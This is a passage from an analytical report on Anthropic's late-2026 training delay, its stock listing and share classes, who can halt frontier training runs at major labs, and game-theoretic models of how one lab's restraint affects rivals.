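Some of these objections have decent replies. The steady releases are compatible with a real delay, because models released in November were pretrained months earlier. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus. Because a false statement there carries legal risk, even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. Jacob Young, another commenter, thought an employee would expose a fake pause. That seems plausible, since many people at Anthropic must know roughly when the run was due to start.

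These replies make it unlikely that Anthropic invented the delay. They are much weaker evidence that it gave up six weeks of progress, because a lab can really postpone a run that would not have been ready on time anyway. To check whether Anthropic gave up that progress, an outside evaluator would need to see the internal schedule from before the decision and records of what the lab used the chips for instead.

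Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI give less access than they promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. Training schedules and algorithms are among a lab's most valuable secrets, so labs are least willing to share the evidence that would best confirm a pause.

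### Whether Anthropic should stop alone

In his second essay, Amodei calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks the benefits are great and authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also believes companies can build it safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and he calls this a race to the top. It works best for the leading company, but he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. A lab that stopped would no longer add to the competition, but it would lose much of its influence over the others.

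Mowshowitz doubts the trade is worth it. Anthropic's lead encourages competitors to hurry as well as to adopt its safety practices, and he thinks even its best practices are woefully inadequate. Amodei concedes that a lab can also set an example from second place, so Anthropic could perhaps slow down and keep much of its influence.

RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defends Amodei by supposing that AI has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly and 60% if a rival does. If Anthropic alone stops, the chance is 60%. If it stays in the race and has a one-in-three chance of developing AI first, the overall chance is about 67%.

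The numbers are only illustrative, but they show what the disagreement depends on. The seven-point advantage disappears if Anthropic's presence makes everyone hurry enough to lower both chances by seven points, or if Anthropic is no safer than its rivals. Anthropic's founders have believed since they left OpenAI that they would be more careful than others, so the company is badly placed to judge whether that is true.

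Lifland thinks the risk is too high for anyone to continue at this speed. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if those talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead.

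If Lifland is right about how much time is needed, Anthropic cannot provide it by stopping alone, because other labs would continue. Stopping could still help persuade governments, because a lab that gave up its own chance of winning would be more convincing than one that asked for limits while releasing new models. But the government might conclude that the remaining labs were handling the problem, and Anthropic could no longer use its own research to show what the newest systems do.

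Mowshowitz objects that Amodei's worry about authoritarian states applies to a pause by one company or country, but not to a universal pause. He would like Amodei to say whether he would want one if it were possible, and he thinks the American lead over China is large enough that China is a weaker objection to pausing than Amodei supposes. He also thinks Amodei hasn't explained why he believes AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would notice if that belief were wrong.

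OpenAI has made a promise like Amodei's. According to NDTV Profit, it said on 30 November that it would give up on superintelligence if building it meant that people lost control of their future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to commit to this. Its proposed thresholds are a first step towards a test for when to stop, but neither company has said publicly which specific finding would oblige it to stop. Until one does, these promises depend on the judgement of the people in charge at a time when they would have the most to lose by stopping.

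Instead of stopping alone, Amodei proposes a law that binds every frontier company. Besides the waiting period, it would require risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside the companies and controls on the pace of frontier development. Regulators could block a model's training or internal use as well as its release. The law would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of being cautious, at least among American labs.

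Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, replied that the regulator would become the single point of failure. He complained that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials with power over it. He also expected the largest labs, which can afford the most lawyers, to shape the rules and keep newcomers out. Anthropic would be one of those labs, so its support for regulation does not by itself show that it is willing to fall behind its rivals. Extending a delay past January while Google and OpenAI kept training would be much stronger evidence.

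## October to December 2026: Anthropic's stock-market listing and who can halt a training run

Anthropic first sold shares to the public while it was postponing its next training run. It filed its prospectus, which describes the company to potential investors, on 26 October 2026, and the shares began trading on 19 November. Eleven days later, Amodei published his essay on the six-week delay. If investors set a lab's pace, a listing should make such delays harder. How much harder depends on what the new shareholders can decide and who inside the company can overrule whom.

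### How much Anthropic raised

Press reports disagree about how much the listing raised because they counted different sales. Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each, or $81.3 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The banks that ran the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, so the public offering closed at $93.5 billion, as the company announced on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). Seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately, bringing the total to $119.5 billion before fees. About $117.6 billion of that went to the company and the rest to its seven co-founders, who sold some of their own shares.

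Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, so a shortage of money was not its reason for listing. OpenAI had also planned to go public in 2026, but Altman said it had postponed its listing to address safety concerns, Business Today reported.

### What each class of share can decide

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides the company's stock into five classes, most of which separate votes from profits:

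| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, earlier investors, founders and staff | One per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
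| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Public shareholders can vote on resolutions and on the minority of board seats that the trust does not fill, but they lose whenever the founders vote together against them. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the founders keep 50.1% of the vote even if Anthropic issues more Class A shares. They own only about 10% of the company, according to *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (The Paypers, 2026).

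Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reported that Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 13%. Both sell it computing power and compete with it. Mowshowitz notes that both hold Class N shares, which do not let them vote to speed Anthropic up or slow it down. They could still pressure it as suppliers.

### Who can overrule whom

Suppose the trustees wanted to stop a training run that Amodei wanted to start. The chain of authority works as follows:

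1. Amodei and his managers decide when to train. The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy.
2. The board can overrule the managers and replace the chief executive.
3. If the board refuses, the trust can replace the directors it elects, who hold most of the seats. It cannot dismiss Amodei itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains.
4. The founders elect the other directors. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of the seven can outvote Amodei. If no majority of them agrees, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders.
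5. The founders and employees can together overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz.

OpenAI's staff reversed their board's decision in 2023 by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff can help reverse a board decision through formal votes. Their voting power depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so employees who joined early and pledged generously have the most. These employees may care more than most about safety, but they may also be especially loyal to the founders.

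If the founders want a delay and investors object, public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, the partners have no general vote, and the trustees, whose purpose is humanity's long-term benefit, have little reason to intervene. The structure therefore protects a delay the founders want, such as Anthropic's in November, much better than it could impose one they oppose.

The trust's majority was also weaker in practice than on paper just before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post (loops, 2026), describes a board with seven seats, four of which the trust can fill. One of those four was vacant in early October. The remaining six directors could have split three against three, giving the chief executive the deciding vote, so the trust could have lost control without any change to the rules.

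Outsiders cannot fully check this because the agreement governing the trust is not public. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors had a "kill switch" over the arrangement. According to the post on LessWrong, the company's certificate of incorporation contained no such power as of October, so it is presumably in the unpublished agreement.

The balance of power will change when most of the founders have left and the Class F share disappears. As KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes, the board will then split into three groups that face election in different years, which makes a hostile takeover slower. The trust will be the strongest body in the company. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. To judge whether a training run was dangerous, the trustees would depend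 heavily on Anthropic's own researchers.

### How investors can press without votes

Goldman Sachs analysts expect Anthropic to spend more cash than it takes in every year until 2030, according to Mint. The company can draw on its reserves for a while but may later have to borrow or sell more shares. Its bonds are rated one notch below investment grade. Investors who disliked a long pause could make its next round of funding more expensive, though they could not forbid the pause.

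A lower share price would also make it harder to hire, since AI researchers expect much of their pay in stock. The founders, unlike the trustees, also have a personal financial stake. Each kept shares worth more than $18 billion, so a 10% fall in the price would cost each of them about $1.8 billion on paper. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so about $360 million of that loss would be their own. That is a lot of money, but people this rich can probably ignore it.

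Anthropic told investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term. Anyone who bought at $83 had that warning, so shareholders who later complain about a safety delay will find it hard to argue that the company misled them about its priorities.

### Competitive pressure in the prospectus

Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The warning confirms that Anthropic's managers see a trade-off between safety work and their competitive position, one that labs often play down in public. It does not prove that they expect to fall behind, because companies list almost every risk they can think of to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits.

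Mowshowitz reads the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI models increasingly build their own successors. By his account, Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. He also concludes from the prospectus that the company will not slow frontier AI development on its own, beyond letting in outside evaluators.

That seems to conflict with a delay that Anthropic made on its own. The most likely explanation is that the delay was short. A lab with a typical lead of about three months can wait six weeks and stay ahead, so a company can refuse in general to pause alone and still delay one run. The prospectus gives little reason to expect that Anthropic would wait a year while its rivals trained.

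Anthropic's revenue grew faster after it released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Its revenue run rate rose from $65 billion at the end of July to $71 billion at the end of September, or about 4.5% a month, and then rose 14% in one month to $81 billion by 31 October. New computing capacity or the end of the summer may explain part of the jump, and one month is a short record, but the timing fits the view that a stronger model brings in money within weeks.

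Anthropic spent heavily on that growth. It went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links the change to computing capacity the company bought at short notice.

### How fast revenue would age without a new model

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue reportedly came from models less than six months old. A simple calculation shows how that share would change if Anthropic released no new models. It assumes that the 80% is spread evenly across models from zero to six months old, that total revenue stays at the October run rate of $81 billion, and that every customer stays with the same model.

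| Time without a new model | Share of revenue from models under six months old | Yearly revenue from those models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | $65 billion |
| Six weeks | 62% | $50 billion |
| Three months | 40% | $32 billion |
| Six months | 0% | $0 |

After six months, the whole business would depend on models of an age that now brings in less than a fifth of its revenue.

Old models earn little today mainly because Anthropic keeps offering its customers something newer. If it stopped releasing new models, most customers would keep using the latest Claude until another company offered something clearly better. Anthropic's lost sales would depend on how many customers left, and would not necessarily reach four-fifths.

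In Ramp's data, about 4% of each AI supplier's business customers cancel every month. At that rate, a lab keeps 78% of its present customers after six months. If an ageing model doubled the rate to 8%, the lab would keep 61%. The additional customers lost, about 17% of the present total, would be worth roughly $14 billion a year if they spent as much as the average customer. The doubling is a guess, and this rough estimate ignores new customers, who would probably be the first to choose a rival's newer model.

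The November delay did not start this clock, because Anthropic can still release models it has already pretrained. The clock would start only if the delay left a gap between releases in 2027.

### Computing bills that continue during a pause

Reports of Anthropic's computing commitments range from about $450 billion to $900 billion. The lower figure, from the Wall Street Journal, covers only cloud contracts, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel. The higher figure, used here, is the $900.9 billion in Anthropic's filing of 10 November, as reported in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). It covers all purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, some of which run until 2045.

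For a pause, the total Anthropic owes matters less than when it is due. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, equal to 87% of its October run rate. Leaving all its chips idle for six weeks would waste about $8 billion of that, but during a pause Anthropic would still need most of them to serve customers and could use the rest for research.

The listing made such a delay easier to afford. The $117.6 billion that Anthropic received would cover about 20 months of computing bills at next year's rate even if it earned nothing, though it would also have to pay staff and other costs. But Business Today put the bills due by 2030 at more than $450 billion, far more than Anthropic has in reserve. It can pay them only if revenue keeps growing, and revenue depends on new models.

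Competition gave Anthropic's leaders reason to secure chips early, but they chose how much to buy and how long the contracts would last. Those choices made a long pause more expensive for whoever runs the company later.

### What the share price can show about the delay

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The company had already disclosed in its October prospectus that it was postponing a training run by more than a month. Investors therefore knew about the delay when they bought a record amount of stock at a price above the $70 to $78 range Anthropic first proposed.

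They might have paid even more without the delay. Prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October and at $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion later that month, The Paypers reported. But the estimate fell after a company briefing on its finances, when investors also learned of its slower third-quarter growth. A fall in technology shares in early November then lowered it further. These figures can't show how much the delay contributed.

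Amodei's essay of 30 November told investors the reasons for the delay and its likely length, but they already knew about the delay itself. Its direct effect on the company's value should be small. If every future profit arrived six weeks late, the company would be worth a little over 1% less at a discount rate of 10% a year. On the first day of trading alone, the shares fell 15% from their peak to their close. A movement of one or two percent on or after 30 November would not stand out among changes of that size.

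Index funds make the price still harder to interpret. When a company joins a market index, funds that track the index have to buy its shares in proportion to its size, whatever its managers have just announced. Indexes often admit a very large company within days or weeks of its listing, so this buying could easily overlap with the days around the essay. The offering put only about 8% of Anthropic's shares on the market, so forced buying could push the price up and hide any disappointment about the delay. A better test would be a long pause announced a year or more after the listing, once index funds had finished buying.

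### Studies of ownership in other industries

No independent frontier lab had gone public before, so the best evidence on how a listing affects research comes from other companies. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, studied American firms that filed to go public between 1985 and 2003, some of which then withdrew. Weak firms are more likely to withdraw, so comparing the two groups directly would mislead. He therefore used movements of the Nasdaq index in the two months after each filing to estimate the effect of listing, because a falling market makes some firms withdraw but should have little to do with the quality of their later research.

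The firms that went public produced about as many patents as those that stayed private. But the quality of their patents, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 40% relative to the private firms. Some of their best inventors left, and those who stayed did less influential work. The listed firms also bought more inventions from outside.

Anthropic's listing made thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper, so it too may lose researchers who no longer need a salary. Losing them would slow Anthropic, but it may not slow the frontier if they join rivals or found new labs instead of retiring. Bernstein also found that research quality fell less at firms whose managers were more secure in their jobs, which is less worrying for Anthropic because its founders are unusually secure.

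His method also describes only firms that would have withdrawn if the market had turned against them. Anthropic was not such a firm, because it went ahead although the Nasdaq had fallen by more than 11% since early October. Patent citations are also a poor measure of how fast a lab develops models. A lab whose researchers were less original might still train better models if the listing raised money for many more chips.

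*Innovation and Institutional Ownership* (Aghion, Van Reenen and Zingales, 2013) followed about 800 publicly traded American firms in the 1990s. Firms produced about 7% more patents, weighted by citations, where institutions such as pension funds held 10 percentage points more of the shares. To check that institutions were not simply choosing innovative firms, the study also used entry into the S&P 500, which leads institutions to buy a firm's shares for other reasons. The link between institutional ownership and patents was stronger in more competitive industries.

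The study suggests that institutional investors help research because they watch a company closely and do not blame its managers for every bad quarter. Chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs after a fall in profits when institutions owned more of the company. Anthropic's founders have little need for this protection because outside shareholders cannot remove them. The study is evidence against the idea that large investors always sacrifice research for quick profits. But investors who tolerate expensive research may want it to go faster, so their patience is not a reason to expect a lab to develop AI more slowly.

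The closest comparison for the OpenAI Foundation is the Danish foundations that control several large companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared foundation-owned companies in Denmark with Danish companies under other owners. The foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Ownership may not explain all of the difference, because founders may give foundations their soundest companies.

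A Danish foundation usually owns a large part of the company and pays for its grants from the profits. OpenAI's foundation has a similar financial interest, whereas Anthropic's trust has none. A foundation can also be patient more easily in brewing than in a market where the lead lasts three months. When Novo Nordisk lost ground to Eli Lilly in obesity drugs, its foundation pushed for faster change, and in 2025 the company replaced its chief executive and much of its board. A foundation that thinks about the long term can still want its company to hurry if it believes falling behind would do lasting damage.

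### Who can halt a run at each lab

Many people can warn a lab about a training run, but few can stop it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as an effective capacity to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene in time to change the outcome. Those who have this capacity must also answer for failing to use it. By this definition, someone who can only recommend halting a training run has no control over it.

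One of their questions is who inside an organisation can actually stop the training of a frontier system. The labs' ownership and boards suggest these answers:

| Lab | Who can halt a training run | Who can replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive or the board | The trust elects most directors, the founders the rest |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or the board, and perhaps the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee | The OpenAI Foundation |
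| Google DeepMind | Its head, Alphabet's chief executive or Alphabet's board | Alphabet's shareholders, among whom Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half the votes |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Nobody without his consent |
| SpaceXAI | Elon Musk | In practice, nobody without his consent |

At each of these labs, the chief executive or owner can stop a training run without asking anyone outside. The labs differ in who else can stop it if that person wants to continue. At Meta and SpaceXAI, a worried director can do little more than resign. At Google, stopping a run against the chief executive's wishes would require the board's approval and probably the consent of Page and Brin, whose votes could decide whether the directors kept their seats. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have a separate body with a public mission that can replace the directors.

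Those bodies would need to act in time. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that nobody can control a system that develops faster than people can check it. They propose that labs publish how long they take to build a system and to check it. A trust that needs two months to investigate a warning, find new directors and win over the staff cannot stop a training run that finishes in six weeks. It could at most stop the release or the next run.

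Outside evaluators can ask, warn or publish, but at most labs they cannot stop anything. Governments can if they choose to, although the American order of June 2026 restricted access to Anthropic's finished models and did not stop the company from training new ones.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want each lab to name the person responsible for a decision, give a date and a number that others can check, and show that someone has used or tested the power to stop while independent observers watched. Anthropic's November delay and OpenAI's September pause meet only part of this standard, since each has a stated length but no named decision-maker or published outside check.

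Nobody yet knows whether a board, a trust or a foundation could halt training against the managers' wishes. A lab could test this without stopping any real work. Its directors could order a small training run to halt at a time the managers did not expect, while an outside evaluator recorded who received the order, who obeyed it and how long the halt took.

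## Models of how far one lab's restraint slows the others

The simple delay calculation assumes that other labs don't change course while one lab waits. Economists and AI researchers have built models in which rivals react, and their results differ considerably on whether one lab's caution slows the others or encourages them to continue. None of the models can forecast a date, but they can help identify what the answer depends on.

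### The first race model

The best-known early model is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

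A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1 a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 as good as its own.

Suppose everyone knows that the leading team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Overtaking gives the second team a payoff of about s − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The second team therefore does better by overtaking whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can't choose a higher safety level than that and still win. With Δ at 0.3 and complete enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety level is at most 0.3, and the risk of disaster is at least 70%. If e is only 0.5, the leader can choose a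 safety level of 0.6, and the risk can fall to 40%. OpenAI's 2018 promise to help a safety-conscious rival that was close to AGI was in effect a promise of low enmity.

More teams raise the risk because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of n teams is 1/(n + 1), or a third for two teams and a sixth for five. With complete enmity, if the leader takes as much care as it can without losing its lead, the average risk of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

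Knowing more about the teams' capabilities can also raise the risk. Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability must choose a safety level that suits the average case. If they learn that they are almost equally capable, each has a reason to cut its precautions to nearly nothing. A team that learns it is far ahead has less reason to cut them, but Armstrong and his co-authors found that the overall risk can still rise.

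This seems to count against OpenAI's idea that labs should publish their progress, though each team in the model decides only once, so no team can see a rival slow down and then do the same.

### When cooperation is possible

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, asked when companies could avoid such a race in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that a company is more likely to cooperate on safety if:

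- it trusts the others to do the same;
- it gains a lot when everyone cooperates;
- it loses little if it cooperates alone;
- it gains little by exploiting the others' caution;
- it does badly when nobody cooperates.

An invented example shows how these conditions interact. Two labs each score 10 if both are careful and 4 if both race. If only one is careful, it scores 2 and the other scores 8. A lab that thinks its rival will be careful with probability p expects 2 + 8p from being careful and 4 + 4p from racing, so it should be careful if p is above one half. If being careful alone scored 3 instead of 2, that threshold would fall to one third.

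A lab therefore needs less trust in its rivals when it has less to lose from restraint. This helps explain why labs have been willing to delay for a few weeks but not a year. It also suggests that boards and safety advocates could make restraint more likely by reducing what a lab would lose, for instance by securing enough cash to cover a pause.

### Gan's model of research, prizes and shared risk

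In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a model to quantify the difference between one lab's restraint and a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each lab divides its computing power among customers (i), research to make models more capable (x) and safety research (s):

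i + x + s = 1

At full speed, the lab gives 45% of its computing power to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety. It keeps the safety share at 5% and chooses x once for the whole period. Its total computing power doubles every six months whatever it decides, but research has diminishing returns, so quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles its pace.

The number of months T that a lab needs to finish depends on x:

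e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

Here x₀ is the full-speed research share of 50%, and T₀ is the 18 months that a full-speed lab needs. The exponent ε, set at one half, represents diminishing returns. Gan sets γ so that research capacity doubles every year, which makes e^(γT) equal to 2^(T/12).

Suppose a lab halves its research share from 50% to 25%:

1. For the full-speed lab, 2^(18/12) − 1 is 1.83.
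2. Halving x multiplies this by the square root of 2, which gives 2.59.
3. Adding 1 gives 3.59, so 2^(T/12) = 3.59.
4. T is therefore 22.1 months.

Halving its research effort delays the lab by only about four months. The slower lab reaches each later stage with more chips than the faster lab had at that stage, and the extra chips make up for much of the lost effort.

Labs also compete for a commercial prize, which one of them wins. A lab's chance of winning is:

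e^(−κT) ÷ the sum of e^(−κT) over all the labs

κ measures how much arriving early helps a lab. Gan sets it at 0.075 a month, so a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. By the same formula, if one of three evenly matched labs arrived six weeks late, its chance of winning would fall from 33% to about 31%.

The risk of catastrophe is common to all the labs. Each lab's research creates some hazard, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys what every lab stood to gain. A lab's payoff is:

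chance of no catastrophe × discount for waiting × (prize × chance of winning it + B)

B is what the company is worth apart from the prize. Gan assumes that the prize is worth three times B and that a lab discounts the future by 0.25% a month.

Delay makes the takeoff safer because safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability arrives. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers cumulative hazard (the running total of risk) by at least:

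Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.0825

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough, about one thirty-third of the reduction needed when labs race. A racing lab ignores the harm its research could do to the others and fears losing the prize, whereas a rule that slows all labs equally doesn't change any lab's chance of winning.

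In one model, three racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the labs, they finish in 69 months and the risk falls to 6%. That rule nearly bans capability research, allowing it only 0.06% of the labs' computing power. Under a milder rule that can delay them by at most 12 months, they finish in 30 months with a 47% risk.

### What one lab achieves alone

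Gan then lets one of the three labs restrain itself while the other two choose whatever research share suits them. The arrival times for the rivals, and for the restrained lab at 10% and 5%, were calculated for this report from his equation.

| Restrained lab's research share | When it finishes | Rivals' research share | When rivals finish | Risk with one lab restrained | Risk if a rule held all three to that share | Part of the rule's benefit that one lab achieves |
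|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 18 months | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 75% | – |
| 10% | 28.2 months | 46% | 18.5 months | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 33.1 months | 44% | 18.7 months | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 69 months | 35% | 20.1 months | 57% | 6% | 27% |

The rivals slow down only slightly. Even when one lab gives up almost all capability research, the frontier reaches the end of the takeoff only two months later.

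The risk falls by 18 percentage points in that case, although the delay is only two months, mostly because the restrained lab creates less danger itself. Gan assumes that each lab creates a third of the hazard, so a lab that nearly stops removes almost all of its own third. That alone would lower the risk to about 61%, and the rivals' slower pace lowers it by another four points. If the danger came only from the most advanced lab, the risk with rivals at a 35% research share would still be about 71%. A lab's restraint therefore reduces the risk much more if its own models are a separate source of danger than if it only affects when the frontier arrives.

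Whether rivals slow down or speed up depends on the size of the prize. When one lab slows down, each of the others has a better chance of winning and therefore more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason for caution. But with fewer serious competitors, a little extra speed may improve a lab's chances more than before, so rivals also have a reason to hurry. When the labs start level, a small act of restraint by one makes the others slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times B, and speed up if it is worth less.

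With two labs, the rival always slows when the other shows restraint, however small the prize. With three, a small act of restraint slows rivals only if the prize is worth more than three times the rest of the company. Gan assumes it is worth exactly three times as much, so a small act has almost no effect on rivals and only a large one slows them. With five labs, the prize would have to be worth more than 15 times the rest of the company. One lab's restraint is therefore more likely to slow its rivals when there are few of them.

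### Which changes break the result

Gan's inputs are assumptions about a scenario, not estimates of what will happen. The 18 months and the 75% risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He also assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research, and sets κ so that this is their best choice. He therefore assumes that three labs would race through the takeoff in 18 months, and uses the model to calculate how much slower they would go under other rules.

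| Assumption | Racing labs | Best common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18 months, 75% risk | 69 months, 6% risk |
| Early arrival matters half as much for the prize | 29.4 months, 49% | Unchanged |
| Early arrival matters twice as much | 14.6 months, 81% | Unchanged |
| Two labs | 27.7 months, 53% | Unchanged |
| Four or five labs | 14.6 months, 81% | Unchanged |
| Full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months | 36 months, 75% | 84 months, 4% |
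| Full-speed risk is 25% | 18 months, 25% | About 48 months, 4% |

In the last two rows, Gan adjusts κ again so that racing labs still spend 50% on research. The 48 months is this report's calculation from the 0.72% research share he reports. Development is slower under the common rule than in the race in every row, but the gap in risk shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21 when the technology is less dangerous.

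With some changes to the assumptions, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race, in which the labs' best choice is a 50% research share. This happens if the full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, if its risk is below about 11.8%, or if more than about 79% of the hazard comes from having dangerous models in use rather than from building stronger ones. The labs can still race in such cases. With κ left at 0.075 and a takeoff of nine or 12 months, they raise their research share to the maximum of 95%.

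The case for delay depends on safety research being productive. If nobody learned anything from it, slower development would only prolong exposure to dangerous models. The racing labs would not slow down, and the common rule would not require them to.

Gan also leaves out things that have mattered to real labs. In the model, serving customers brings in no money during the takeoff, so a lab that waits doesn't lose sales or struggle to pay its computing bills. This probably makes restraint look cheaper than it is. On the other hand, each lab fixes its research share at the start, so rivals can't notice a lab's restraint and gradually copy it.

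Safety rules that don't limit speed can make labs race harder. In Gan's model, when every lab must spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the racing labs raise their research share to 75%, the most they can, because speed is now less dangerous. The risk still falls, but only to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% if a common rule also limits research. He concludes that September's White House accord, which covers controls and audits but not speed, would not slow the race.

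Labs slow to the coordinated pace if they all publish every capability finding immediately, because no lab can get ahead and each lab's research speeds up every lab. Arbel and Tokson's argument that leaders accelerate their followers relies on a weaker form of the same mechanism. Gan presents immediate, full publication as an ideal case, since real labs publish late and selectively, and foreign competitors could read the findings too.

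### Two firms that watch each other

When asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis said, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it was very hard to make an enforceable agreement.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms could stop developing a technology without a formal agreement. In their model, both firms develop at the same speed until they stop, and neither can restart. The chance of a disaster depends on the more advanced firm. The danger comes from developing the technology, so it ends once both firms have stopped. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's.

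A firm gains from continuing as long as its profit would grow proportionally faster than the hazard, the chance per unit of time that a disaster ends all profits. Early on, when the hazard is low, a firm whose rival stops keeps going and takes the advantage. Once the hazard passes a threshold, a firm that sees its rival stop prefers to stop as well. If each firm sees the other's decision immediately, neither goes past the threshold, because whichever stops first knows the other will follow.

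In one of their examples, the threshold is:

(1/0.4) × ln((0.3 + γ/2)/0.2)

The 0.3 is how fast a firm's market grows as its technology improves, and γ is how strongly its market share depends on being ahead. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. If market shares don't depend on technology, γ is zero and the threshold comes at time 1.0. If γ is 1, the threshold comes at 3.5. Rivalry can therefore lead the firms to develop the technology more than three times as far before both want to stop, even though they have full information and agree about the danger.

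The second condition is hard to meet in practice. In September, Amodei thought AI was approaching a critical level of danger, while Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. By this logic, a lab that believes the risk is still low will exploit a rival's pause, even if it would have matched the pause had it thought the risk was serious.

Stopping is harder when firms are slow to learn of each other's decisions. If a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay, the firm that stopped loses profit to its rival during that delay and remains exposed to disaster. If the average delay is long enough, both firms may race forever, in which case disaster is certain. If it is short, both eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second and may wait for proof that the other has stopped.

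Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing forever are both possible. Faster news can at first make stopping harder, because a firm loses less by waiting for the other's decision, but very fast news makes stopping easier again.

Outsiders could not verify Anthropic's November delay, so by this logic it gave rivals little reason to follow.

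### Pauses that end, and progress that stays hidden

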